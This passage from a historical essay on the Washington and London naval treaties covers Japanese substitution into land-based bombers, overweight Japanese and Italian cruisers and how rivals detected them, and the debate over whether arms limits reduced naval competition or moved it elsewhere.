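Japan completed fewer ships of all three types per year after the treaty than before it. The new ships were larger, so tonnage fell less than numbers, and cruiser tonnage may not have fallen at all. Japan might have built even fewer of these ships if it had been free to keep building battleships, which it could barely afford. It seems to have put its effort into making each ship larger and more capable, rather than spending the savings from battleships on many more small warships.

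### Land-based bombers

After 1930 Japan could no longer freely expand its cruiser, destroyer or submarine force, but no treaty limited land-based aircraft. In 1931 Vice Admiral Shigeru Matsuyama, the director of the Naval Aviation Department, considered how best to attack an American fleet. He doubted that submarines and destroyers would be effective. He thought carriers would be, but the treaties limited them, so he recommended developing heavy land-based bombers or flying boats that could work with the main fleet.

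Matsuyama considered the limit on carriers and chose a weapon it did not cover, which is some of the clearest evidence of substitution in the period. The Japanese navy followed his idea with the Type 96 bomber of 1936, which could carry 800 kilograms of weapons and, according to Tsukamoto, had a maximum range of more than 3,000 nautical miles. The Type 1 bomber followed, and the navy had 324 in service before the Pacific War. Japanese planners intended to fly land-based aircraft from islands such as Saipan, Palau and Truk, which lay across the likely American route.

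Aircraft designers also had to make trade-offs. The navy wanted long range so that it could strike before the Americans could hit back, and Cho says it neglected protection to gain speed and striking power.

Japanese naval spending also shifted toward aviation. In 1931 the navy's budget fell by 23.8 per cent, but its spending on aviation rose by 9.1 per cent. Aviation's share of the budget grew from 14 per cent in 1930 to 34 per cent in 1937. The London treaty probably sped up this shift but did not start it, because the share had already grown from less than half a per cent in 1916 to almost 9 per cent in 1923.

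### Did the treaties cause carrier aviation?

The historian John Kuehn, a former naval aviator, thinks the treaties helped the US Navy innovate. In an interview about his book *Agents of Innovation* (2009), he gives most weight to Article XIX, the freeze on Pacific bases, because it meant the fleet would have to fight its way across the ocean from island to island and bring its repair and supply facilities with it. Kuehn argues that the General Board therefore drew up plans for a fleet that hardly depended on land bases, though the navy did not build most of the ships before the war. In 1922 the board wrote a naval policy explicitly based on the treaty, and the navy distributed it throughout the fleet.

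Kuehn is responding to an older view, held by the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, that the treaties left Guam and the Philippines defenceless and the navy worse prepared for war. Both views could be partly right, because the United States may have lost the islands more easily as a result of Article XIX and also become better at fighting without them.

Kuehn's book studies three programmes: the modernisation of old battleships, floating dry docks and other mobile bases, and the flying-deck cruiser. The first two support his point about a fleet that could operate far from home, but they are weaker evidence about carriers. The US Navy never built the flying-deck cruiser. Pearlman (2010) reviews the book favourably in *Agents of Innovation* but finds its discussion of flying-deck cruisers too long. Pearlman links the freeze on battleships more directly to carriers, explaining that it led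 the navy to put more money, time and imagination into carriers and submarines.

In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the head of the US Navy, recommended more emphasis on carrier aviation, along with longer-range submarines, modernised battleships and 10,000-ton cruisers, to make up for the bases lost under the treaty. The treaty had given the admirals a reason to want more carriers, but they still needed funding, and President Coolidge told the navy to choose between these options and cut its requests.

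The Americans also had reasons that predated the treaty. They had been planning a war across the Pacific since 1906, and the lack of bases there had shaped their cruiser plans before the Washington conference. Article XIX made a difference only if the United States would otherwise have built up Guam and the Philippines, and it is far from certain that Congress would have paid for this. Soon after the First World War, Admiral William Sims was arguing that a carrier could destroy a battleship. As president of the Naval War College, he tested the idea in war games, which helped persuade Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's aviation bureau, that carriers could do more than support the battle fleet.

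The pace of the shift to carriers also depended on advances in aircraft. In the early 1920s, aircraft had short ranges, poor radios and little chance of hitting a moving warship. Japanese aircraft sank the battleship *Iwami* with three bombs in 1924, but it was a scrapped ship used as a target. Even in the early 1930s, Japanese planners expected carrier aircraft to be effective only in daylight and good conditions. Better engines and airframes would have made carriers more dangerous regardless of the treaties.

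*Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) points out that the American, British and Japanese navies faced new technology, smaller budgets and arms treaties at the same time. This makes it hard to isolate the treaties' effect by studying one navy. Comparing several is more helpful, because they responded differently to the same agreement.

Britain had the same carrier allowance as the United States and began with a lead. In 1921 a British civilian mission took 27 pilots and engineers to Japan to teach the Japanese navy about aviation. Yet by the late 1930s Britain had fallen behind both the United States and Japan in carrier aviation. It had no single enemy to plan against for most of the period, and it needed many light cruisers to protect its trade. It also left control of naval aircraft to a separate air force for years. France and Italy had allowances of 60,000 tons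 each, but France completed only one carrier and Italy none. A generous allowance and a freeze on battleships were not enough to make a navy develop carriers.

Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* argues that technology gives a navy new possibilities, but institutional learning determines whether the navy achieves them. This fits the British case fairly well, though learning was easier for the Americans and Japanese because each knew whom they expected to fight and where.

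Japan offers the best evidence of the treaties' influence, but it also shows that this influence was limited. Cho considers the treaties crucial because they led to two large carriers Japan had not planned and later made aircraft more valuable as a replacement for restricted ships. He treats better aircraft technology as necessary but not sufficient. Tsukamoto gives more credit to the navy's organisation, including the aviation department it set up in 1927, new careers for aviators and intensive training. He finds that carriers were one of several alternatives to the battleship and not necessarily more important than heavy cruisers, submarines or destroyers.

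These explanations are compatible. The treaties better explain why Japan had such large carriers by 1928 than how it learned to use them. Its senior officers still expected battleships to win the war, and some resisted new ideas about air power. In 1938 the naval staff stopped Minoru Genda, an aviator who taught at the staff college, from lecturing on naval strategy and tactics because it thought he would ruin the students' strategic thinking. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto did not propose the carrier attack on Pearl Harbor until January 1941, and the staff approved it only that October.

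After the limits expired, Japan began a new programme in 1937 that included two 64,000-ton battleships, the *Yamato* and *Musashi*, and two large carriers, the *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku*. Most of its admirals still wanted battleships, even though the treaties had stopped Japan from building them for more than a decade. But the navy also kept building carriers when it no longer had to use them as a substitute for battleships. Tsukamoto counts nine Japanese carriers totalling 149,000 tons at the start of the Pacific War, against seven American ones totalling 155,000 tons.

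## Concealed violations and how rivals detected them

Japan's small carriers and convertible tenders were lawful, but Japan and Italy also built at least a dozen cruisers that weighed much more than the two countries declared. Some of the extra weight was deliberate and some was a mistake. Other navies stretched the rules openly. These cases are easy to confuse because each left a navy with more than the treaties seemed to allow.

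Using a gap in the rules was lawful. In 1936 Britain had too many heavy cruisers under the treaty, because its four old Hawkins-class ships had 7.5-inch guns and so counted as heavy. According to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Britain planned to give three of them guns of less than 6 inches and count them as light cruisers, in place of an equal tonnage of smaller ones. It would disarm the fourth for use as a training ship. The hulls would stay as large as before, but the treaty classified cruisers by their guns, and the Americans knew about the plan.

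A government could also rely on a disputed reading of a clause, as the United States did with the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

Some ships came out heavier than their designers intended. Japan designed the experimental light cruiser *Yubari*, laid down in 1922, to match the speed, range and broadside of its earlier light cruisers on 57 per cent of their displacement. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke 2016), a study of American intelligence on Japan, reports that the finished ship was 419 tons overweight, or nearly 14 per cent. It was still far below the treaty limit of 10,000 tons.

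Italy's Zara class is the clearest case of a deliberate false declaration. The Italian naval command wanted an armor belt nearly 8 inches thick, eight 8-inch guns and a speed of at least 32 knots. Its designers found they could not fit all this within the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. The command let them exceed the limit but told them to save weight where they could, so they thinned the belt to 5.9 inches and left out the torpedo tubes. Italy still declared the ships at 10,000 tons.

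### The American carriers and the 3,000-ton clause

The Washington treaty limited converted carriers to 33,000 tons. But a clause in its rules on replacing ships let a navy add up to 3,000 tons to each of its "retained capital ships or aircraft carriers" for bulges against torpedoes or deck armour against bombs. The US Navy applied this clause to the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, so that each could reach 36,000 tons.

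This reading had some merit. The clause referred to aircraft carriers and "existing tonnage", and both hulls existed, though unfinished, when the powers signed. The navy would have had a fairly good case if it had completed the ships at 33,000 tons and added the protection a year later. Building the protection in from the start gave the same result for less money.

But Article IX capped this kind of conversion at 33,000 tons, a limit that would mean little if a navy could immediately add 3,000 tons. The 3,000-ton allowance was for reconstructing ships that a navy already had and was keeping, whereas the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were unfinished battlecruisers that the United States would otherwise have scrapped. These objections seem stronger than the American argument, because a specific ceiling would normally override a general allowance.

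The extra tonnage came to 9 per cent of each ship's limit, not much less than the excess on some Japanese cruisers, but the Americans did not hide it. The navy's published ship lists gave 33,000 tons and noted that this left out the treaty allowance for protection against air and submarine attack, so any other signatory could read the claim and dispute it.

### Declared and actual weights

The table compares what Japan and Italy declared with later estimates. The Myoko-class and Takao-class figures come from the military history site Weapons and Warfare, and the Mogami-class figure comes from Navypedia.

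| Class | Declared tons | Actual standard tons | Excess | Basis of the actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myoko | 10,000 | about 11,250 | 12.5% | estimated from the *Nachi*'s weight on trials, which included part of its fuel |
| Takao | 10,000 | 13,350 | 33.5% | the *Maya* after a wartime refit, not when new |
| Mogami | 8,500 | 11,200 | 32% | the last two ships, after the navy had strengthened them |
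| Zara | 10,000 | 11,330–11,710 | 13–17% | standard displacement of the lightest and heaviest ships |

Only the Zara row is a straightforward comparison. The Takao figure includes a great deal of equipment that the navy added after 1932, when the ships were new, so it does not show their original weight. They were probably overweight from the start, since Pyke finds the same problem in every Japanese cruiser design of the period after the *Yubari*, but by how much is uncertain.

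The estimate for the Myoko class depends on how much fuel was aboard. The designers expected a ship of 10,000 tons standard to weigh 11,850 metric tons on trials, with two thirds of its fuel and supplies. The *Nachi*, the first of the class to be finished, weighed 13,338. Raising the standard displacement in the same proportion gives about 11,250 tons. If all the extra weight was in the ship itself rather than its load, the figure is about 11,450. Another published figure is 10,980, so the class probably exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by 10 to 15 per cent.

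Hall mentions reports that the Myoko and Takao classes were some 3,000 tons over the limit. This seems too high for the Myokos as built. The *Nachi*'s trial weight comes to about 13,100 treaty tons, so someone who compared it with the 10,000-ton limit without subtracting the fuel would have found an excess of about 3,000 tons.

Pyke gives the newly completed *Mogami* a "normal" displacement of 11,169 tons. That figure includes some fuel, so the ship's standard displacement must have been lower then.

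Even a small excess legally made a cruiser a capital ship, which Japan had no right to begin in the 1920s. Italy could perhaps have built the Zaras lawfully, since the treaty let it start replacing its old battleships in 1927. But it would have had to declare their true weight and count them against its battleship tonnage.

Other navies complied. The *Pensacola*, at about 9,100 tons, was 9 per cent below the 10,000-ton limit, and France's *Algérie* and Britain's Kents, as first built, were within or close to it. Britain later rebuilt the Kents, which put them over the limit by about 600 tons on the highest estimate, and it is unclear whether the Admiralty ever told the government. Much of this growth came after the Washington treaty had expired.

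American designers left a margin in case a ship came out too heavy. The Japanese naval staff asked for designs with no margin and then added to them. After several classes came out overweight, Japan had good reason to expect that the next one would too.

### Who knew in Japan

The original design for the Myoko class met the limit. Captain Yuzuru Hiraga, the naval architect in charge, persuaded the staff to accept a shorter range and no torpedoes in return for ten main guns instead of eight. He thought that torpedoes stored inside the hull, above the engines, would be as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy. The navy approved this design in August 1923, at 10,000 tons standard.

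Hiraga was then promoted, and another constructor took over. The navy's torpedo specialists persuaded the staff to put the torpedoes back, and the staff also raised the number of 4.7-inch guns from four to six. During construction the navy changed the twin torpedo tubes to triples, and in 1928 it added deckhouses for extra living space. The staff calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons. Because the design was already at the limit, Weapons and Warfare concludes that the staff knowingly exceeded it.

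The *Nachi* came out almost 1,500 metric tons above its original trial weight. The staff had ordered about a third of the excess. The rest was unplanned, though the navy could have removed equipment to compensate and did not.

Japanese constructors also knew the result. Hiraga's surviving papers include a table comparing the planned and completed weights of the 10,000-ton cruisers, which the University of Tokyo catalogues as *一万噸級計画完成重量比較表 4.12.20*. The title ends with a date, almost certainly 20 December 1929, since 1929 was the fourth year of Emperor Hirohito's reign. Four months later Japan signed the London treaty, which set Japan's heavy cruiser total by counting each of its eight largest ships at exactly 10,000 tons. The catalogue entry does not show who else saw the table, so it is uncertain whether Japan's delegates in London knew that figure was false.

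The design for Japan's Mogami-class cruisers was already 1,000 tons heavier than the figure Japan declared. The ships later grew by perhaps another 1,700 tons, mostly because of repairs to weaknesses the design had caused. Japan made the false declaration deliberately, but the ships exceeded it by much more than anyone had planned.

### What the extra tonnage bought

Italy gained the most from exceeding the limit because its designers planned to exceed it. At the rough armour weights used earlier for an American cruiser, the *Zara*'s belt and main deck would have weighed about 1,700 tons. The class was between 1,330 and 1,710 tons over the limit, so if the Italians had met it by cutting only armour, they would have lost most of that armour.

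In practice they would also have cut other things, so it is fairer to compare the *Zara* with a good lawful ship. By the American penetration figures, the *Zara* was safe from 8-inch shells over a band of ranges about 5,000 yards wider than that of the New Orleans class, which stayed close to 10,000 tons. Not all of this advantage came from the excess tonnage, since the *Zara* also had one gun fewer and did not need to carry fuel for the Pacific.

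This advantage was real but limited. In March 1941 British battleships caught the *Zara* and *Fiume* at close range at night off Cape Matapan, Greece, and destroyed both with shells that no cruiser's armour could have kept out.

The *Myoko* class also gained a good deal from exceeding the 10,000-ton limit. Cutting the extra 1,250 tons would have made the ships much weaker, or slower. Removing two of the five main turrets with their ammunition would have saved about 420 tons, and removing the whole 4-inch belt would have saved at least 520, leaving about 300 tons still to cut.

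But the unplanned part of the excess did some harm. The ships floated deeper than intended, leaving only about six feet of the belt above the water amidships and about one foot near the ends. A hit above the belt could let in the sea in bad weather. The navy ran the speed trials with the ships almost 1,000 metric tons lighter than the proper trial weight, and even then only two of the four exceeded the designed 35.5 knots.

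The Mogamis gained least for their size. Much of the added weight went into bulges and stronger hulls, which made the ships safe to use but added no guns. Pyke argues that they badly violated the treaty and still missed many of the benefits, because they were not designed from the start for the weight they reached.

Japan gained roughly 20,800 undeclared tons across its fleet, about a tenth of its whole cruiser allowance under the London treaty, or the equivalent of two more large cruisers. This estimate assumes that the Takaos were as overweight as the Myokos when new, which would give those eight ships 10,000 undeclared tons together. The four Mogamis eventually had another 10,800. The gain in fighting power was probably smaller, because much of the weight went into correcting mistakes.

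### Detection without inspection

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar agreements, found no sign that the naval negotiators had considered creating a body to check compliance. Governments relied on each other's good faith and on naval attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad. If the other parties discovered that one had broken the treaty, they were free of their own obligations.

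Hall argues that navies were easier to limit than other forces because a warship "could be easily measured" and was hard to hide. This is true of the ship as a whole, but an extra 1,000 tons inside it was much harder to see.

A solid box 600 feet long, 65 feet wide and 18 feet deep in the water would displace about 20,000 tons. A cruiser with those dimensions would weigh 10,000 tons if the underwater part of its hull filled half the box, and 11,000 tons if it filled 55 per cent. A foreign naval architect with the published dimensions could therefore detect a large excess over the declared weight, but not an excess of 10 per cent unless he also knew the shape of the hull under water.

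Watching how low the ship floated was not much better. An extra 1,000 tons would lower this cruiser only about 15 inches in the water. A Kent could carry more than 3,000 tons of fuel, which made a bigger difference, so an observer on the quay could not tell whether a cruiser floating low was over the treaty limit or had just filled its tanks.

American attachés in Japan had good access at first, as Pyke's account of their visits to the Sasebo naval yard shows. In 1929 an attaché saw the *Haguro*, a Myoko-class cruiser, closely enough to correct errors in American drawings of the class. In 1931 a Japanese officer volunteered that the navy lacked an effective paint to keep its ships' bottoms clean. The Americans did not get in again for almost five years. In 1936 they had to protest to the yard's commander before they could enter some workshops, and the attaché reported that "no information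 of any value was given". In 1937 the Japanese kept them away from the slipways and dry docks.

Even attachés who got close to the ships did not learn their weight. After a naval review in 1936, one attaché unexpectedly travelled back aboard a Takao-class cruiser, but he recorded only that its superstructure was extraordinarily large. The attachés had no special training in spotting technical changes, though a better-trained officer probably could not have detected the excess weight by walking the deck either. American naval intelligence later issued a handbook with accurate drawings of the Japanese cruisers, but it understated the displacement, the speed, or both for every class of heavy cruiser.

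The false figure of 8,500 tons for the *Mogami* class also made true information harder to believe. In April 1940 the attaché in Tokyo reported that the ships now had ten 8-inch guns and that Japan had designed them for the change from the beginning. He was right, and someone had seen two of the ships with the new guns. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report because it thought the design could not bear the weight of the turrets, a reasonable objection for an 8,500-ton ship. News of the *Mogami*'s disastrous trials had also encouraged Americans to think of the class as barely seaworthy light cruisers.

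In June 1942, after the Battle of Midway, the Americans photographed the burning wreck of the *Mikuma* and used the photographs to make a good estimate of the ship's displacement. Pyke suggests they would probably have assessed the class correctly before the war if the first design had been less flawed.

American officers also suspected violations that had not happened. They came to believe that Japan was secretly fortifying the Pacific islands that it governed under a League of Nations mandate and that foreign naval officers could not visit. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Japanese records do not support the charge for the treaty years. But the suspicion helped convince American officials that Japan would not keep its promises, and some officers who had scorned inspection began to want it.

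A later false alarm was more expensive. The Americans received reports, which they considered reliable, of Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns. No such ships existed, even as designs. Pyke says the United States ordered six large cruisers of the Alaska class to counter them, and that Japan then planned large cruisers of its own to answer the Alaskas.

The 1968 study concluded that the naval treaties "appear to have been honored by their signatories". It also found no meaningful link between inspection and compliance, partly because the Versailles treaty had many inspectors and many known violations, while the naval treaties had neither. But inspectors find violations, so an agreement without inspectors will tend to look cleaner than it is. The study was probably right that governments keep agreements they have freely negotiated better than those forced on them, but the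 displacement figures show that its naval evidence was still incomplete more than thirty years after the ships were built.

### The *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

The British got a much better look at an Italian cruiser by accident. In August 1936 the *Gorizia*, the heaviest of the Zara class, was returning from a visit to Germany when its aviation fuel tank exploded near Tangier. The damage was serious, and the ship put into the British base at Gibraltar for temporary repairs.

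In dry dock the whole hull is exposed, so dockyard staff can measure its shape and see the thickness of damaged plates. The British officials who examined the *Gorizia* concluded that it was well over 10,000 tons, and the actual excess was about 1,700 tons. The repairs were complete by 9 September, and the ship went home without a formal complaint from Britain. The naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island says that the dockyard's findings went quietly up the chain of command but that Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised them with the Italian government.

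The blog does not explain why, but the circumstances suggest several reasons. The Washington treaty had less than four months left, and Italy had not signed the looser successor treaty that March. The Washington treaty also had no penalties or court, and under Article XXI an injured party could at most ask for a conference. Britain could have declared itself free of the limits, but it had just spent a year trying to save some of them.

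Relations with Italy were already bad after its invasion of Abyssinia, and Britain was trying to keep the other powers out of the Spanish Civil War. Four overweight cruisers were a minor grievance by comparison. Britain had also held back before. Hall explains that it never used the London treaty's safeguard clause to answer French and Italian building, because it feared upsetting the balance with the United States and Japan.

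The American failure to act against Japan is easier to explain, because Washington mostly accepted the declared weights and had no proof that they were false. Even proof might not have changed much, since an accusation would have had little effect without the threat of a new naval race. The US fleet was below its treaty limits for most of the period, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argues that public opposition to rearmament left the government unable to make that threat in 1935 and 1936.

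### The *Yamato* was secret but lawful

The battleship *Yamato* did not violate the naval treaties, though writers sometimes cite it as the prime example of Japanese cheating. Its 18.1-inch guns and size far exceeded the Washington limits, but as Time reported in 1936, those limits barred signatories from laying down such a ship only until the end of that year. Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937 and its sister *Musashi* in 1938, and it had not signed the 1936 treaty.

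Japan began planning the ships in the autumn of 1935, while the Washington treaty was still in force. The treaty barred parties from building or acquiring oversized battleships, but not from designing them.

The navy still went to great lengths to hide the ships. According to Pyke, it concealed part of the cost by budgeting for destroyers that did not exist, and officially described the 46-centimetre guns as 40-centimetre. At Kure it fenced off the slipway and covered the harbour-side windows of passing trains. At Nagasaki it hung huge curtains around the *Musashi* and built a two-storey warehouse to block the view from the American consulate. A British assistant attaché who visited in January 1939 saw welding lights through the screens and used them to estimate that the hull was more than 720 feet long, when it was actually over 830.

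One of the admirals present could not help smiling when a naval spokesman denied that Japan was building any ships "of 40,000 or 45 ...". The denial was literally true because the battleships Japan was building were larger.

Other governments acted on this suspicion, though they had not acted on the *Gorizia*. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States formally asked Japan about reports that it was building 46,000-ton battleships, as Time described. Japan would not give them the assurance they wanted. The three powers then used the 1936 treaty's escape clause to raise their own battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. They had no proof, but this treaty gave them a practical way to respond without it, and by then all three were rearming.

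Even the new limit was almost 20,000 tons below the *Yamato*'s actual displacement. In December 1944 American naval intelligence still listed the ship at 45,000 tons, with nine 16-inch guns.

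## Whether the treaties reduced naval competition or moved it

The treaties did not end naval competition for good, since the battleship race resumed in the late 1930s. Some critics argue that the limits never reduced it, even in the 1920s, because navies competed in other ways. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms control agreements usually "merely shift that competition into other uncontrolled areas".

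The argument needs three premises:

- Governments still want to outdo their rivals after they accept a limit.
- They can do so with weapons that the agreement leaves free or limits less.
- Those weapons are about as useful and affordable as the ones they gave up.

If all of this is true, total competition should stay about the same. But if the substitutes are worse or cost more, a navy that switches to them competes less effectively than before. The dispute is over how much effort moved, since hardly anyone doubts that some did. Japan's land-based bombers alone are good evidence of that.

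### The motive to compete

In the preamble to the 1922 treaty, the powers stated a modest aim, "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (The World and Japan Database, *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1922). Hughes claimed much more during the conference, saying that the treaty "absolutely ends" the naval race.

Many admirals certainly still thought in terms of a race. The historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, finds it ironic that Japan adopted the idea of an inevitable war with the United States in its defence policy just when the treaty had left neither navy able to attack the other across the Pacific.

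But admirals needed money, and their governments were often unwilling to provide it. In 1919 the British government told its armed forces to assume that there would be no great war for ten years, and it renewed the assumption annually. Hall finds that Britain and the United States did not build up to their limits on smaller warships until the very end of the treaty period. Both expected the next conference to lower the limits, so building up to them seemed wasteful. In 1930 only Japan was at or near its limit in every class of smaller warship.

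Some naval building was not a response to rivals. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) points out that Britain based its battleship strength on what other navies had but its cruiser strength on the needs of its empire. He counts a buildup as an arms race only if each side sets its forces by the other's, so a navy that wants seventy cruisers whatever anyone else builds is not racing. The Americans at Geneva understandably had trouble telling such a navy from one that was.

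The motive to compete therefore stayed strong in the Japanese navy, but it weakened a good deal in the British and American governments.

### Tonnage and money

Navies had many other ways to compete, including cruisers, carriers, submarines, aircraft and torpedoes. It is less clear that they put as much effort into these as they would have put into battleships.

*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) counts 66 capital ships that the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped or cancelled. The table takes their tonnage from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). Its American figure is lower than Salmond's because Salmond's matches Hughes's opening offer. The next column gives the tonnage of the 8-inch cruisers that the same countries laid down between 1922 and 1930, using declared weights for Japan and 10,000 tons for each American ship.

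| | Capital ships given up, tons | 8-inch cruisers laid down, tons | Cruisers as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 771,000 | 110,000 | 14% |
| British Empire | 591,000 | 146,800 | 25% |
| Japan | 415,000 | 108,400 | 26% |
| Total | 1,777,000 | 365,200 | 21% |

This comparison makes the treaties look better than they were, because many of the scrapped ships were old and their owners had paid for them long before. It also leaves out carriers and smaller warships.

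A stricter comparison includes only the ships the United States was still building. It gave up thirteen of its fifteen unfinished capital ships. Even if these had averaged only 35,000 tons, the new treaty maximum, they would have totaled 455,000 tons. By the end of 1930 the United States had laid down 110,000 tons of treaty cruisers and turned two of the thirteen hulls into carriers, with a combined declared tonnage of 66,000. The cruisers and carriers together came to 176,000 tons, less than two fifths of what it gave up.

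A count of every warship laid down would be even better, but the published totals conflict. Japan, at least, completed fewer cruisers, destroyers and submarines per year after 1923 than before.

British spending also fell. The plans for 1922–23 had included £11.8 million for four new capital ships, according to Hansard's *Admiralty Office*. After the treaty, the navy asked for £721,000 towards the two battleships it could still build. Its total request was £64.9 million, though a critic in parliament put the real cost at £69.2 million, partly because the navy was using up stores it already had. The request fell to £58 million the next year and £55.8 million the year after (Hansard, 1925).

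The Spectator reported that the navy would also lose 20,000 officers and men in 1922, and the dockyards more than 10,000 workers. Lord Lee, the minister in charge, said that only prompt ratification of the treaty by all the powers could justify these cuts. His successor told parliament in March 1923 that, without the treaty, the navy's budget would probably have reached its lowest point two years earlier (Hansard, 1923). The cancelled ships support this claim, though ministers had an obvious interest in making it.

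Cruisers did not absorb the savings at first. The £55.8 million for 1924–25, the year Britain laid down its first five treaty cruisers, included £1.8 million for new construction. That was less than a sixth of what Britain had planned to spend on four capital ships in a single year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the yards started the cruisers late in the year and most of the bills came later. Some of the saving was therefore only a delay, and by March 1925 the next minister was complaining that his predecessors' economies had left him to ask for an increase.

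The evidence for Japan and the United States is thinner. Japan's naval budget grew almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921, and its prime minister, Korekiyo Takahashi, told parliament that the conference would let Japan cut military spending and "have a little surplus for the future". American defence spending was $675 million in 1922–23, compared with $316 million in 1913–14, according to Hansard (1923). These figures combine army and navy spending and are not adjusted for inflation, so they are weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

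The collapse of Britain's naval industry also suggests that cruisers did not fully replace battleships. If they had, the firms that made heavy guns and armour should have lost some work but stayed fairly busy. Hall describes how some private yards turned almost entirely to merchant ships and others closed. The makers of guns and armour plate fared worst, and by the end of the 1920s the only supplier left was a combine, Vickers-Armstrong. American yards suffered less because fewer of them specialised in warships.

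Hall also thinks the limits on ship size, together with small budgets, slowed technical change. A battleship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier, and Hall finds no other peacetime period of that length in the previous century when this was true. The most important advances came in aviation, radar and anti-submarine methods, which the treaties hardly restricted. This is some evidence that the treaties redirected naval competition, though aircraft and radio were also improving for civilian reasons.

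### Would the cuts have come anyway?

Governments might have stopped building battleships even without a treaty. The British navy's spokesman told parliament in March 1922 that Britain had scrapped or otherwise disposed of nearly 2.5 million tons of warships since the war (Hansard, 1922). Japan's navy minister, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, had concluded that his country could not afford its building programme, and he wanted a chance to scrap it. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, considers it unlikely that Congress would ever have paid to finish the American programme of 1916.

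Costlow concludes from such evidence that arms control mostly records decisions that governments have already made. If so, the treaties deserve less credit for the savings and less blame for shifting money into cruisers, since governments would soon have stopped spending it on battleships anyway.

This probably goes too far. Each government wanted to stop, but none could be sure the others would. Harding was ready to join the race if the other powers refused to agree, and Maurer and Maurer think a refusal would have helped him get a naval programme through Congress. Kato and the British finance minister, Austen Chamberlain, both expected to lose that race. The treaty let all three countries stop together, which made the cuts safer and probably deeper.

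Taken together, the figures show that the treaties substantially reduced naval competition in the 1920s, especially for Britain and the United States, rather than only moving it. Japan moved more of its effort because its navy had the strongest motive to do so and was trying to offset a lower ratio.

### The historians' dispute

Opinions of the treaties have changed with the politics of the day, as Ernest May explains in a foreword to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. In the 1920s people admired the conference as bold risk-taking, but by the 1940s many saw it as wishful thinking. Harold and Margaret Sprout supported both views in the first serious history, published in 1940, arguing that the conference had prevented an arms race but had also encouraged illusions in the democracies.

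During the Cold War, the political scientist Hedley Bull revived the idea that arms limits redirect competition. He warned that limits on battleships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines, and that an American-Soviet agreement covering only long-range nuclear weapons might have a similar effect. May also cites Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) among studies that drew a different warning from the naval treaties, that public opinion may hold one government to an agreement, or even below its limits, while doing little to restrain the other.

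Costlow argues both that Japan and Britain turned to better cruisers and that the treaties made Britain and the United States slow to rearm in the 1930s. Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next agreement might limit, and politicians in London hoped for further reductions. Costlow quotes a warning in a Japanese government paper of September 1941 that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. On this view, the slow American start gave Japan a reason to attack while it still had a chance.

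These two criticisms are hard to apply to the same country. If Britain and the United States had kept competing as hard as ever by other means, they would not have been so unprepared. Both criticisms can be right only if Japan redirected its effort while Britain and the United States mostly cut theirs, and the spending and building figures roughly fit this pattern.

Defenders of the treaties reply that elected politicians, not the limits, kept the American navy small. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at London in 1930, wrote in his memoirs that Congress and the president, with the public's support, had blocked warship construction.

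Andrade gives good evidence for this. In May 1930 Congressman Fred Britten proposed building about 240,000 tons of carriers, light cruisers, destroyers and submarines to bring the fleet up to the London limits by 1936, at a cost of more than $500 million. Congress took no action, and a much smaller bill, for $91 million, also failed. On 12 September 1931, six days before Japan invaded Manchuria, the chairman of the House committee that controlled spending said that "no wars are in sight", so there was no need to build to treaty strength.

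Costlow could still answer that the treaties encouraged this complacency, and Hall's account of governments waiting for the next conference partly supports him. But the United States could legally have built those 240,000 tons and chose not to. Andrade adds that without the Washington treaty, Japan would probably have had more than three battleships for every five American ones. He concludes that the treaties generally made the United States safer.

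The treaties also improved relations between some of the signatories. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's 2010 history, historians now generally agree that the treaties promoted international harmony and reduced defence spending, but did not end the competitive spirit among naval professionals. Relations improved most clearly between Britain and the United States. Their governments were quarrelling bitterly over cruisers in the late 1920s, but their naval delegations were working closely together by the mid-1930s. Hall argues that by accepting equality, Britain avoided a race it would have lost and kept the goodwill of a country whose industry it would need in a major war. Shared fear of Japan and Germany also brought the two countries closer.

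Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1993), which the same history cites, reviews another debate, over whether governments can limit weapons without settling the quarrels behind them. The Washington conference did both. Along with the naval limits, it produced agreements on China and the Pacific and replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance, which the Americans distrusted. The London treaty of 1930 dealt only with navies.

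### Huntington's case for competing in quality

Even if the treaties moved some rivalry from the number of battleships to the quality of cruisers, that may have been an improvement. In his 1958 essay, Huntington argued that quantitative arms races, in which each side adds more of the weapons it already has, were more likely to end in war than qualitative ones, in which each side replaces its weapons with better types.

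His first reason was cost. Building ever more weapons takes a growing share of a country's money and people, so governments stir up hostility towards the rival to justify the sacrifice. Eventually the public may prefer war to the continuing strain. Better weapons need not cost more overall if they replace old ones. Huntington notes that British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though Britain introduced a revolutionary battleship, the *Dreadnought*, in those years.

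Huntington also thought that competition in quality kept rivals more equal. In a race for numbers, the country with greater resources eventually pulls ahead, and the loser may decide to fight before its position gets worse. He compared a race for numbers to a marathon, and a race for quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes in which everyone returns to the starting line whenever a new weapon appears. Because scientists in different countries tend to solve the same problems at about the same time, no lead should last long.

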